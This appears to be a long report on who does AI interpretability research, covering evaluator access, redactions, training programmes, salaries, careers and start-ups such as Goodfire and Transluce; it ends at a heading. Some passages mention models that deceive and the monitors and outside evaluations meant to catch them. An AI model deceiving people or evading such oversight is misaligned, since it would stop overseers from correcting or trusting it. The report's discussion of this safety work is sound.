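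According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

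METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other people need to see this kind of evidence because they might interpret it differently. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of rapid acceleration complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence.

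Less redaction than this is possible. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons may be sincere, but both favor redaction, so an outsider can't tell which one led to any particular redaction.

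In October Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a substitute for publishing everything. The evaluators see the confidential material and report their reasoned conclusions, and they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and computing credits from companies and couldn't do this work without their cooperation. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that it can act as a check under those conditions, though its reviews have been blunt, which suggests that it isn't holding back much. The arrangement still depends on company policy, and six METR employees with this access can't replace a field in which anyone may try to prove a result wrong.

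### Reviewers make mistakes as well

Peer review isn't an especially reliable alternative. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Acceptance at a conference is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality.

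Reviewers can also be hostile to a whole approach. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he was concerned by reports that ICML had rejected a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability "on seemingly pretextual grounds". If so, he thought, academics were harming themselves just when they were looking for ways to stay relevant. He added "if true" and didn't say what the grounds were, so he was repeating an allegation he hadn't established. ICML had hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024, and its 2025 programme included a different one on making interpretability useful in practice. The mechanistic workshop went ahead at NeurIPS that December. Conferences turn down most workshop proposals, including good ones. The rejection delayed the organisers by some months and doesn't show that academia was excluding the field, though Amodei is probably right that some academics disliked the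 newcomers, given how publicly they had complained.

University researchers have their own reasons to overstate their results. Students need papers to graduate and professors need them to win grants, and a paper that explains how a model works is more attractive than one that explains only a third of it. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, complained in 2018 that machine-learning papers often presented speculation as explanation and failed to identify what had produced an improvement.

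In well-known, mostly academic work on where models store facts, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to identify certain layers, then changed a fact by editing weights in those layers. Readers took the successful edits as confirmation that patching had found the right place. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues, at Google and the University of North Carolina, compared the two steps for many facts and found that where patching located a fact barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. The editing method still worked, but its success was no longer good evidence of where the model stored its facts.

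The conference reviewers and many readers missed this mistake. Other researchers found it because Meng and colleagues had used an open model and released their code. If Anthropic makes a similar mistake about Claude, only its staff can find it, and they may be busy with the next release.

### Should some of it stay secret?

Some safety researchers have worried about the opposite problem, that interpretability research is too open. In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who soon afterwards co-founded Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan discussed this concern on LessWrong. Understanding how a network works may help someone build a better one. If published findings speed up AI's abilities more than they help people control AI, publishing them does net harm. Interpretability findings had already helped researchers build a better model on a small scale. The Stanford researchers who built a language model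 called H3 used tasks inspired by induction heads to work out what earlier designs of its type lacked.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended judging each finding separately, showing work with a high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. But it is hard to tell which findings have that potential. When Anthropic described induction heads, it would have taken some foresight to see that the finding would help a Stanford team design a competitor to the standard architecture.

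Most of the progress in AI since then has come from more computing power, better data and new training methods, so H3 looks more like an exception than the start of a trend. The argument is therefore weaker for a typical paper on circuits than for the tools that companies now use in audits. The tool that helped Anthropic trace the Russian replies to faulty training data improved Claude as a product and made it better understood, and other developers can use the published code for the same purpose.

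A small trusted circle for sharing findings would probably include staff at AI companies, because they have the expertise and the models. They are also best placed to turn a finding into a more capable system, while university researchers would mostly be left out. The secrecy might slow down companies outside the circle, but it would help those inside, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose.

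Errors are also more likely to go unnoticed when outsiders can't test the tools. Much of the evidence about where sparse autoencoders fail, and Belinkov's partial defence of them, came from people who could download the autoencoders and test them. A safety team that relies on a flawed tool to decide whether a model is deceptive could misjudge the model, so it needs people who can find the flaw more than it needs a head start over its rivals.

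## Where are researchers trained, and how have they chosen where to work?

Researchers who can find flaws in a safety team's tools have usually learned how from a professor. This is one of the simplest arguments for doing interpretability research in universities. Samuel Marks worked at Northeastern before running auditing games at Anthropic, and Philippe Chlenski helped develop the transcoder at Columbia before working at Meta. A company that hires such researchers gets years of training it didn't pay for. It has less reason to provide that training itself, because a researcher can take a general skill like activation patching to a competitor.

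Two leaders in the field are exceptions. Chris Olah, who built Anthropic's interpretability team, has no degree, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's, stopped after a bachelor's. Both learned mostly by working beside more experienced researchers, which universities are good at arranging but other places can arrange too.

### Courses and doctoral groups

Students often learn about interpretability in a broader course. At Stanford, Christopher Potts's course on natural language understanding has covered probes and experiments that swap activations, and its lectures are free online. Harvard has a dedicated graduate course, which Hima Lakkaraju first taught in 2019. It spends a good deal of time on methods such as LIME and SHAP.

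A course can teach someone to run a patching experiment in a week or two. Learning which experiments are worth running takes much longer, and doctoral groups exist to teach this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, Nanda explained that researchers find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but may wait months to find out whether a project was a good idea, so they need to see many projects succeed or fail before their judgement improves. A supervisor with better judgement can steer a student away from some of the failures.

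Nanda's list of recommended interpretability groups includes David Bau's at Northeastern, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's at Harvard, and about ten others. There is no good public count of doctoral students in interpretability. Even at a generous ten students per group, the groups on Nanda's list would have little more than a hundred, and many of those students work on other subjects.

### MATS and ARENA

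The best-known course outside universities is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. It brings about 30 people at a time to London for roughly a month, and far more people work through its free exercises on their own. Callum McDougall wrote much of the interpretability material. Students build a small language model from scratch, then practise activation patching, probes and sparse autoencoders.

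Nanda assumes this sort of speed in his advice to beginners. He tells them to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then to work in sprints of a week or two and continue only the best ones. Someone could get from the first tutorial to a real project in about three months, partly because the experiments are inexpensive to run and give quick results. But Nanda warns that people who take this route don't learn to work in a large codebase shared with hundreds of others. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising candidates.

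MATS gives its fellows a mentor as well as exercises, and they work full-time on research for several months. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026, according to an analysis by MATS. Much of the research has been on interpretability. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of the fellows' final presentations featured it.

Nanda is one of the mentors. He takes about eight people every six months, puts them in pairs, gives each pair a project and meets them for an hour and a half a week. He usually doesn't read their code. He uses the time to help them decide what to try next, which takes him little effort but is a skill they would need years to learn alone. By 2025 he had supervised about 50 people in four years, and around seven of them were working at frontier AI companies. Few professors supervise 50 doctoral students in a career, though Nanda supervises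 each fellow for months rather than years.

MATS has surveyed its alumni twice, and both surveys probably overstate the share who stayed in the field, because people who had left were probably less likely to respond. In 2024, 72 people responded, 46% of those who had completed the first four programmes. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

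A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS's breakdown by employer is nearly unusable because the categories overlap. Of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, 94% counted as working for an AI safety organisation and 100% as working for a frontier lab. Asked what had helped them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. So the programme both trains researchers and helps employers find them, much as a well-known doctoral group does.

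AI companies also provide some training. The Anthropic Fellows Program produced the original version of the tool that describes activations in English, and Nanda mentors while working at Google DeepMind. But universities teach many more people, including people who haven't yet decided that they care about AI safety.

### When professors leave

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that after AI professors left their universities between 2004 and 2018, students from those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's models. Gofman and Jin considered other causes, such as changes in the university or its city, but thought these unlikely.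 They judged the best explanation to be that the founders knew less about AI.

The finding is worrying for a field with so few groups. If a university's only interpretability professor leaves, there may be nobody left who can supervise a thesis on the subject. The finding may apply less to interpretability, though, because founding a start-up is very different from reverse-engineering a language model, and a motivated student today can learn a lot from free courses that didn't exist in 2018.

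Almost all the growth in AI jobs has also been outside universities. Eastwood's *Study* describes research by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that the number of academics doing AI research had stayed roughly flat since 2006 while hiring in industry had risen eightfold. Ahmed worried that this left fewer people to train the next generation. Part-time arrangements, like Yoav Artzi's with Google DeepMind, reduce the loss somewhat.

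### Where new doctorates go, and what they earn

In June 2025, Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported fears of an academic brain drain and noted that 70% of new AI doctorates had gone to the private sector in 2023. The figures were already moving the other way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these numbers for new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in one of three sectors:

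| First job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 (77%) | 288 (65%) |
| Academia | 79 (22%) | 145 (33%) |
| Government | 3 (1%) | 9 (2%) |
| Total | 362 | 442 |

This seems to be weaker evidence against a brain drain than Stanford HAI takes it to be. Industry hired slightly more people in 2024 than in 2022, and its share fell only because there were more graduates and most of the extra ones stayed in universities. Many of them probably took temporary postdoctoral jobs and may move to companies later. We also can't tell from the counts whether companies were hiring the graduates universities most wanted to keep.

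Newer figures suggest that the change may not last, though they cover all of computing and so aren't directly comparable. According to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, industry's share of new American doctorates with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. The trend comes from 63 departments, and in the wider 2025 survey, departments didn't know what more than a quarter of their graduates were doing.

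The supply of researchers may soon shrink. Those 63 departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, but they admitted 15% fewer new doctoral students than in 2024. If that decline continues, universities and companies will compete for fewer researchers around 2030.

The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives 2025 median salaries of $131,032 for an assistant professor, $203,943 for a full professor and $66,504 for a postdoc. American universities usually pay professors for nine months, and a professor with grants can often earn up to three more months' pay over the summer. All three months would bring the median assistant professor's pay to about $175,000. In 2025 Anthropic advertised interpretability research jobs at roughly $315,000 to $560,000 before any shares, which is 1.8 to 3.2 times as much.

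This gap is specific to AI companies. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports a survey of 150 organisations, which found that employers in general expected to pay new engineering doctorates an average of $117,375 in 2026 and those in computer science slightly more. An assistant professor earns more than that. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta, by contrast, had offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctorate at the University of Washington. Deitke wasn't an interpretability researcher, and almost nobody in the field gets offers that large.

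### The price of freedom

If scientists value freedom, a university should be able to hire them for less. It is hard to measure how much less, because the best scientists tend to get jobs with more freedom and more pay, which can make freedom look as if it costs nothing. Scott Stern, the economist whose results Aghion and colleagues used in their model, got around this in 2004 by asking biologists finishing postdoctoral jobs about every offer they had received. He could then compare offers made to the same person. The comparison amounts to estimating

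ln w_ij = a_i + b·S_ij + e_ij

where w_ij is the salary that employer j offered scientist i, S_ij is 1 if the job allowed the scientist to publish and 0 if it didn't, and a_i covers everything about the scientist that would raise or lower all of their offers. The last term, e_ij, is whatever is left over. A negative b means that scientists pay for the freedom to publish. A discount of 25%, around the middle of what Stern found, corresponds to b ≈ −0.29. Someone with an offer of $100,000 from an employer that allowed publication could expect about $133,000 from one that didn't.

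Averages like this hide large differences between people. In 2014 Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach published *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, a survey that asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra a company would have to pay for them to give up publishing. Some wanted a large premium and others wanted little or nothing. If interpretability researchers differ as much, universities will keep attracting the ones who care most about publishing, even at much lower salaries.

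The pay gap at AI companies is far larger than Stern's discount, so it can't only be compensation for lost freedom. The companies are also bidding against one another for scarce skills. Interpretability researchers may not give up much freedom to publish, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have let their teams publish a great deal. Losing the choice of research question may be a bigger sacrifice, but neither study measures it separately.

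### Is a doctorate worth it?

Nanda sees a doctorate as a place to learn research, and thinks people are wrong to assume they have to finish it. He told 80,000 Hours that an advantage of a doctorate is that students can work on whatever they want and "no one can really stop you". They can spend years on a niche subject that no company would fund. They can also learn to set the agenda for a whole series of projects. Nanda thinks the field needs more people who can do this, and a junior researcher in a company may get little practice at it if managers have already set the direction.

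Nanda also sees serious drawbacks to a doctorate. It takes four to six years that the student could have spent getting experience on an industry team. Pressure to publish discourages students from admitting the limitations of their work. The pay is poor, the student may have to live in a city they wouldn't have chosen, and a bad supervisor can make them miserable. He has heard of supervisors who delayed their students' graduation to get more work out of them.

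Nanda mainly concludes that the choice between a university and a company matters less than people think, because supervisors differ more from one another than the two settings do. A good supervisor in either setting is better than an industry manager who wants only an engineer or a professor who is never there. He thinks the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. He advises applicants to talk privately to a supervisor's current students, and warns that a supervisor with a great reputation is "a trap" if those students have bad things to say.

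This is sensible advice, but it is based on Nanda's experience, not on a study. He has seen many junior researchers, though mainly ones who wanted to work on AI safety and did well enough to get into MATS. He skipped the doctorate and hires people out of doctoral programmes, and he admits to being biased. Even if he is right, the setting still matters, because a superb professor who can teach someone to ask good questions about Claude can't show them its activations.

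Adam Gleave, who co-founded the safety research group FAR.AI after a doctorate at Berkeley, argued in 2024 that more people entering AI safety should do a doctorate. Gleave wrote that the field was short of people who could lead research, and that independent work or an engineering job usually trained leaders much less well. A doctorate gives someone time to develop ideas, see them fail and come up with better ones. It also comes with several years of funding, while independent researchers have to keep applying for grants.

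A doctoral place may also be easier to get. American and Canadian computing departments that answered the 2025 survey received about 47,000 doctoral applications and made nearly 6,000 offers, or one for every eight applications. The rate at MATS is one in 18, and most doctoral applicants improve their odds by applying to several universities. However, the best AI groups are much harder to get into than the average department. Taking a doctoral place could also do more to increase the number of people working on safety, because a safety organisation that rejects one candidate will probably hire another who cares about safety, while a university might have given the place to someone with no interest in it.

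People who advise against a doctorate mostly object that students work far from the problems AI companies face. Company staff hear about a safety problem when it appears and can see whether their solution works in a product. A doctoral student may have to guess what the problems are, spend a year on one, and then find that nobody uses the result. This is a fair objection to a thesis that claims to make deployed models safer, but it applies less to basic research, which nobody expects to go straight into a product.

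Mental health is another common reason. In 2018 Teresa Evans and colleagues surveyed about 2,300 graduate students, mostly doctoral students, and found that 41% had scores indicating moderate to severe anxiety, compared with 6% of the general population. They recruited through social media and email, so unhappy students may have been more likely to reply, but the difference is still large. People blame it on years of work alone, uncertain results and anonymous reviewers, which are all familiar in interpretability.

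Nanda's answer to most of this is to leave when something better turns up. He suggests that doctoral students seriously consider other options at least every six months, and points out that many universities allow a year's leave, so students can try a job without committing to it. This is good advice for students but less good for universities, which lose their most promising researchers just as they become able to teach others.

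### Five careers

Rowan Zellers turned down several professorships in 2022 to join OpenAI. *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* describes Zellers's job search, which included conversations with more than 160 professors. Zellers builds AI systems that combine language and vision, and had come to think that universities were becoming a bad place to do it. Showing that such a system worked at scale could take years of a student's time and more than $100,000 in computing, while universities rewarded people for writing many papers. Zellers feared that no academics might be left working on the subject by the time a new professor came up for tenure, in about seven years.

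Zellers also wanted to concentrate on one problem, whereas a professor has to teach, apply for grants and sit on committees. Zellers reasoned that tenure would protect a particular job, but industry researchers could move more easily if they disliked theirs, and that professors could in theory choose any problem but might lack the money or support to work on it. Zellers and a partner also wanted to live in a city where they didn't need a car, which ruled out many college towns.

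Zellers's main reason applies only partly to interpretability, because researchers in the field mostly study models that someone else has paid to train. The complaints about committees and college towns apply to any professor.

David Bau moved in the other direction, starting a doctorate at MIT after about two decades as a software engineer, including at Microsoft and Google, and then becoming a professor at Northeastern. His Galileo story suggests that he values the freedom to ask questions that have no use yet. His time in industry probably helped with NDIF, since few new professors would have known how to build such a large piece of shared software.

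Chris Olah dropped out of university to help defend an acquaintance against criminal charges. He studied machine learning on his own and got an internship at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. He later worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. He got into research through a company because it judged him on his work and didn't require the degree a university would have asked for. His team at Anthropic has hired people from physics, neuroscience and other fields. One recruit, who had enjoyed graduate school but paused a doctorate to join, found it hard to imagine going back.

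Nanda's path was less direct. After a mathematics degree at Cambridge he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but spent a year on three AI safety internships, at Oxford, Berkeley and DeepMind. He didn't enjoy any of them much. Olah then offered him a job at Anthropic, where he found he loved interpretability. He left after a few months, worked independently, and joined DeepMind in 2022. 80,000 Hours reports that he now thinks he took the Anthropic job for the wrong reasons. In his view, he worried too much about whether he wanted to do interpretability in the long run, since switching turned out to be fairly easy, and gave too little weight to learning from Olah and to how much the subject excited him.

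The clearest recent example of a researcher moving from a university to an AI company is Josh Engels, who joined Google DeepMind in 2025. He was doing well in an interpretability doctorate when Nanda persuaded him to drop out a few years early. Nanda wrote the published account, so it explains why he wanted to hire Engels better than why Engels accepted. Recent moves from AI companies into university interpretability groups are harder to find. Sarah Wiegreffe became a professor at Maryland in 2025, but she came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

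People who publish accounts like these aren't a fair sample of those who faced the choice. Zellers had several good offers and wrote after only half a year at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours had advised Nanda and presents his career as an example of what its advice can do. People who regret a decision have less reason to write about it, and some have had a strong reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. We can learn from the accounts which reasons people consider, but not how often each reason decides the matter or how often people turn out to be right.

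### Is it wrong to work for an AI company?

Some people think it is wrong to work at an AI company, even for the higher salary and better access. They argue that AI companies mainly produce more powerful AI, which may kill a great many people if nobody knows how to control it. In their view, safety staff make this easier, because their work reassures customers and governments and much of it improves the product. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers they prefer. This made chatbots good enough to sell. Interpretability research could similarly help engineers build more efficient models.

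The critics also doubt that a new employee can change a company from within. Safety-minded people have tried and left. An employee who plans to warn the public will probably get only one chance, may not be senior enough to see the important evidence, and may convince nobody with it. Working among colleagues who believe in the company can also gradually change a person's opinions.

Nanda accepts that safety work often makes models more useful. He thinks it should, because the aim is a model that does what people want, and customers want that too. He would ask whether a project helps safety more than it helps AI progress in general. He answers the objection that a company would do such useful work anyway by saying that companies are less efficient than outsiders imagine. If nobody has prepared, engineers facing an urgent problem will usually add training examples of the right behaviour. That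 often works, but Nanda doubts it would work for a model that deceives people. He wants every company building frontier models to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders believe.

He also argues that people inside a company know what it takes to get a method used. Suppose researchers found a feature in Gemini for being ethical and wanted to turn it up for every user. This would add very little computation, but engineers would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams depend on, and those teams would object. A separate program that only reads Gemini's output would meet much less resistance. Academics often forget to check how frequently harmless requests set off a monitor for harmful ones, which can decide whether a company will use it.

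According to Nanda's interviewer, Beth Barnes of METR is more sceptical because technical people who join companies hoping to influence big decisions spend most of their time on research and may lack the necessary political skill. Nanda partly agrees. He says a few senior people at Google DeepMind do most of the persuading, and the rest of the safety staff help by giving them evidence and finished code. He thinks joining a company in the vague hope of making it safer is probably better than nothing, but much worse than joining with a plan.

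Nanda has a good answer to the claim that safety staff achieve nothing, but the public evidence for it is limited. Anthropic's published audits include no case in which an interpretability finding stopped a release. He has a weaker answer for people who think the company shouldn't be building the model at all, because they don't think better monitoring justifies helping with a reckless project. The disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether other companies would build the same models anyway, and knowing more about interpretability won't settle either question.

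AI companies can still use the work of researchers who take university jobs. For example, the attribution graphs that Anthropic has used in auditing Claude build on the transcoder, which university researchers helped develop. A researcher who wants to avoid helping AI companies would have to be careful about which methods they publish, as well as about who pays them.

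## Do non-profits, start-ups and joint projects avoid the choice?

Non-profits and start-ups can also do interpretability research, and some people think the work belongs there rather than in universities or AI companies. Such an organisation could keep a permanent team, unlike a university lab staffed by students. It also wouldn't be selling the model it studied, which an AI company would be, and it could work with several developers at once.

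The US National Science Foundation is trying a general version of this idea. In December 2025 it announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund teams outside traditional academic institutions, according to The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative, Researchers Respond*. The teams are supposed to produce prototypes that lead to products, so the plan suits a start-up better than it suits research on David Bau's questions about belief and meaning. Inna Vishik, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, welcomed the plan but hoped it wouldn't "cannibalize" the agency's spending on basic science.

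### Transluce and EleutherAI

In October 2024 Transluce released Monitor, a free tool that shows which neurons influenced an answer from Llama 3.1 8B. The model was known for answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Using Monitor, the researchers found neurons related to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8, and to the attacks of 11 September. When they switched such neurons off, the model got the comparison right. A university group could have found this, since the weights are public, but few would have had the engineers to turn the method into a tool for others to use.

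Much of the money comes from people who work at AI companies. In 2025, Anthropic employees gave 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI employees another 6%, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations came from personal holdings and had no conditions, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers and bars anyone with a significant stake in one from evaluating its systems. These rules are sensible, and there's no sign that the donors have steered the work, but their wealth probably depends on companies that Transluce might have to criticise.

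Its access to closed models depends on the companies more directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which its staff were due to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI supplies the models (including at least one it uses only internally), the computing power and the desks, and must approve each person. Transluce supplies the staff and some of its tools, and takes no payment. It controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

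Transluce plans to disclose which of its requests for further access OpenAI turned down, more than most company papers offer. It also states that its access isn't "employee-like", the standard that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four outside organisations could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. The published terms pose a further problem for interpretability research, because they cover the models' written reasoning and records of past tests but don't mention activations.

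EleutherAI mostly avoids these negotiations by working on open models, several of which it trained itself. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and set up a non-profit institute in 2023. TechCrunch reported then that its backers included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the design-software firm Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. So it also relies on money from the industry, though mostly from firms that don't compete to build frontier models.

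In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI published an unfavorable result about sparse autoencoders. They trained several on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only around 30% of them were shared across the different starts. If features were simply the model's own concepts, the starting values shouldn't have mattered so much. EleutherAI published this despite having put a good deal of work into autoencoders itself, though it had no product that depended on them.

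Researchers at a non-profit of this kind don't have to write a thesis, as students do, or protect a product, as companies do. But EleutherAI's researchers have no more access to Claude than a professor has, and Transluce has access to OpenAI's models only as long as OpenAI allows it.

### Goodfire

Tom McGrath helped found DeepMind's interpretability team and left Google in March 2024 to start a company that would make interpretability "useful", according to Longterm Wiki. His co-founders at Goodfire, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from a recruiting start-up. Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI and later joined them, said in Goodfire's first funding announcement that there was a "critical gap" between frontier research and practical use. This criticism applies to universities as much as to AI companies, since neither had made the methods easy for other people to apply.

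Investors put in $7 million in August 2024, and the two later rounds bring the total to $207 million. Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to IT之家, which is 2% of the 2025 round and less than 0.5% of the total. The venture capital firms matter more, because they will want a return of many times their investment.

This much money doesn't necessarily buy more understanding. In a 2025 interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, McGrath said he would like to spend a million dollars on training a single interpretability tool but didn't think he would learn a million dollars' worth from it. He thought the field was short of good methods. If he was right, a university group with four GPUs was at less of a disadvantage than its hardware suggested. But the newer tool that describes activations in English has since given companies a better use for their computing power.

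Customers influence what Goodfire studies. One of the first was Prima Mente, a start-up whose model looks for Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA from the blood. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Goodfire found the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, a sign of the disease that earlier research hadn't covered. Goodfire has also worked with the Mayo Clinic on medical genomics, and with the Arc Institute, a non-profit biology lab, on a DNA model called Evo 2. Arc supplied the model and Goodfire the interpretability methods. They first looked for features matching known biology, such as types of RNA, and then for concepts that might be new.

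In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho gives a scientific reason for this choice as well as a commercial one. A biological model learns from measurements of the physical world, so researchers can check whether a feature corresponds to something real. Nobody has an equivalent check for a feature labelled "deception" in a chatbot. This is a good argument that university researchers could use too. But a DNA classifier has no goals and no reason to mislead anyone, so success with it is weak evidence that the same methods would expose a scheming chatbot. There may also be no customers willing to pay for research on how models represent meaning.

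Goodfire is now working on chatbots again, for OpenAI. Its researchers will monitor training runs from inside OpenAI and try to find out why models misbehave. According to ITPro, the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi was glad that OpenAI was getting the help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

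Contract work will let Goodfire see signals from inside a frontier training run, which hardly any professor has seen, and OpenAI's staff can act on what Goodfire finds. But a supplier that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be tactful about its customer in public, and OpenAI may consider the most interesting findings confidential. Goodfire publishes most freely when no customer's secrets are involved, as in its neuron study of an open Qwen model. An outsider soon tested that study's figures. Goodfire also sells tools such as Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own model.

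A start-up also benefits when its subject looks promising. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons during the talks about buying Goodfire. A claim that networks are easier to interpret than people thought helps a company that sells interpretability. Cammarata may well believe the claim, and the evidence has to hold up either way, but professors rarely have billions of dollars at stake when they publish an essay. The company's independence also depends partly on price, since a higher offer might have persuaded its managers to sell.

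Goodfire therefore avoids the university's shortage of engineers, and it isn't tied to one developer's models. But like an AI company, it has to earn money, and it also has customers who can object to publication.

### Working together without moving

Researchers in universities and companies often write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), which lists the field's unsolved problems, has co-authors from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Goodfire, METR and elsewhere. Agreeing on a list of questions is relatively easy because nobody has to share a model.

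In 2023 Lisa Schut, an Oxford doctoral student, studied AlphaZero while working at Google DeepMind, which has never released the model's weights. She and colleagues there, including McGrath, searched the model, which had learned by playing against itself, for chess ideas that people hadn't discovered. They compared its activations along the line of play it chose with those along lines it rejected, and looked for directions that separated the two. They kept a direction only if a second network could learn the idea from examples and if it seemed to be missing from human games. Then they gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these ideas, and all four did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

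Bau and colleagues cite this work as proof that people can learn from superhuman systems, and mention that one of the players later became world champion. He was already one of the best players alive, so his title is no evidence that the lessons helped. The study also had only four players, and practice could explain part of their improvement. But this is still one of the few cases in which researchers extracted something from a closed model's activations and taught it to people.

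Google DeepMind supplied the model, AlphaZero, along with the computing power and most of the team, while the lead author, Schut, came from Oxford. The idea also seems to have come largely from the company, since Been Kim, a co-author there, had argued in a 2022 talk for learning new concepts from machines. Schut got access that no Oxford grant could have bought. Another Oxford student who doubted the result and wanted to test it would have had to use Leela Chess Zero, an open imitation of AlphaZero, and would have faced the usual questions about whether findings from a substitute model apply to the original.

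Fellowships are a more regular way for companies to bring in outsiders. Anthropic advertised its 2026 programme at $3,850 a week for four months, with about $15,000 a month for computing. At $3 an hour per chip, the computing budget would rent nearly seven H100s around the clock, which is more than most academics have. Anthropic also told applicants to expect to use mainly open models and public services, on projects that fitted its priorities. Fellows therefore get money, a mentor and better hardware, but not necessarily access to Claude's activations or a free choice of question. Even so, one fellow came up with the first version of the description tool.

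Other organisations have copied the format. Goodfire brought people to San Francisco for three months in autumn 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Fellowship Fall 25*. OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in April 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Safety Fellowships as Reasoning Transparency Window Closes*. These schemes compete for a small number of people. Ho guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, which is somewhat lower than other estimates.

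Some people hold two posts. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas have combined Harvard professorships with work at Google, and Sarah Schwettmann has been a research scientist at MIT while running research at Transluce. A double post lets someone teach while keeping a company salary and access to the company's models. The professor's students don't get that access, though, and the professor can't share confidential information from the company with them. Goodfire employs professors on leave, but a professor on leave doesn't take on new students.

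Meetings cost less than any of these arrangements. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic invited researchers from universities and companies to "Interpretability: the next 5 years" and asked them to write short discussion papers beforehand. Potts put a draft online so that people who weren't invited could argue with it too. He advised relying less on AI safety, which can't have been Anthropic's preferred advice, so the hosts evidently hadn't invited only people who agreed with them. An event like this can stop two communities from rediscovering each other's results, which would be valuable in this field, but it didn't give the academics access to more models.

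### A research commons

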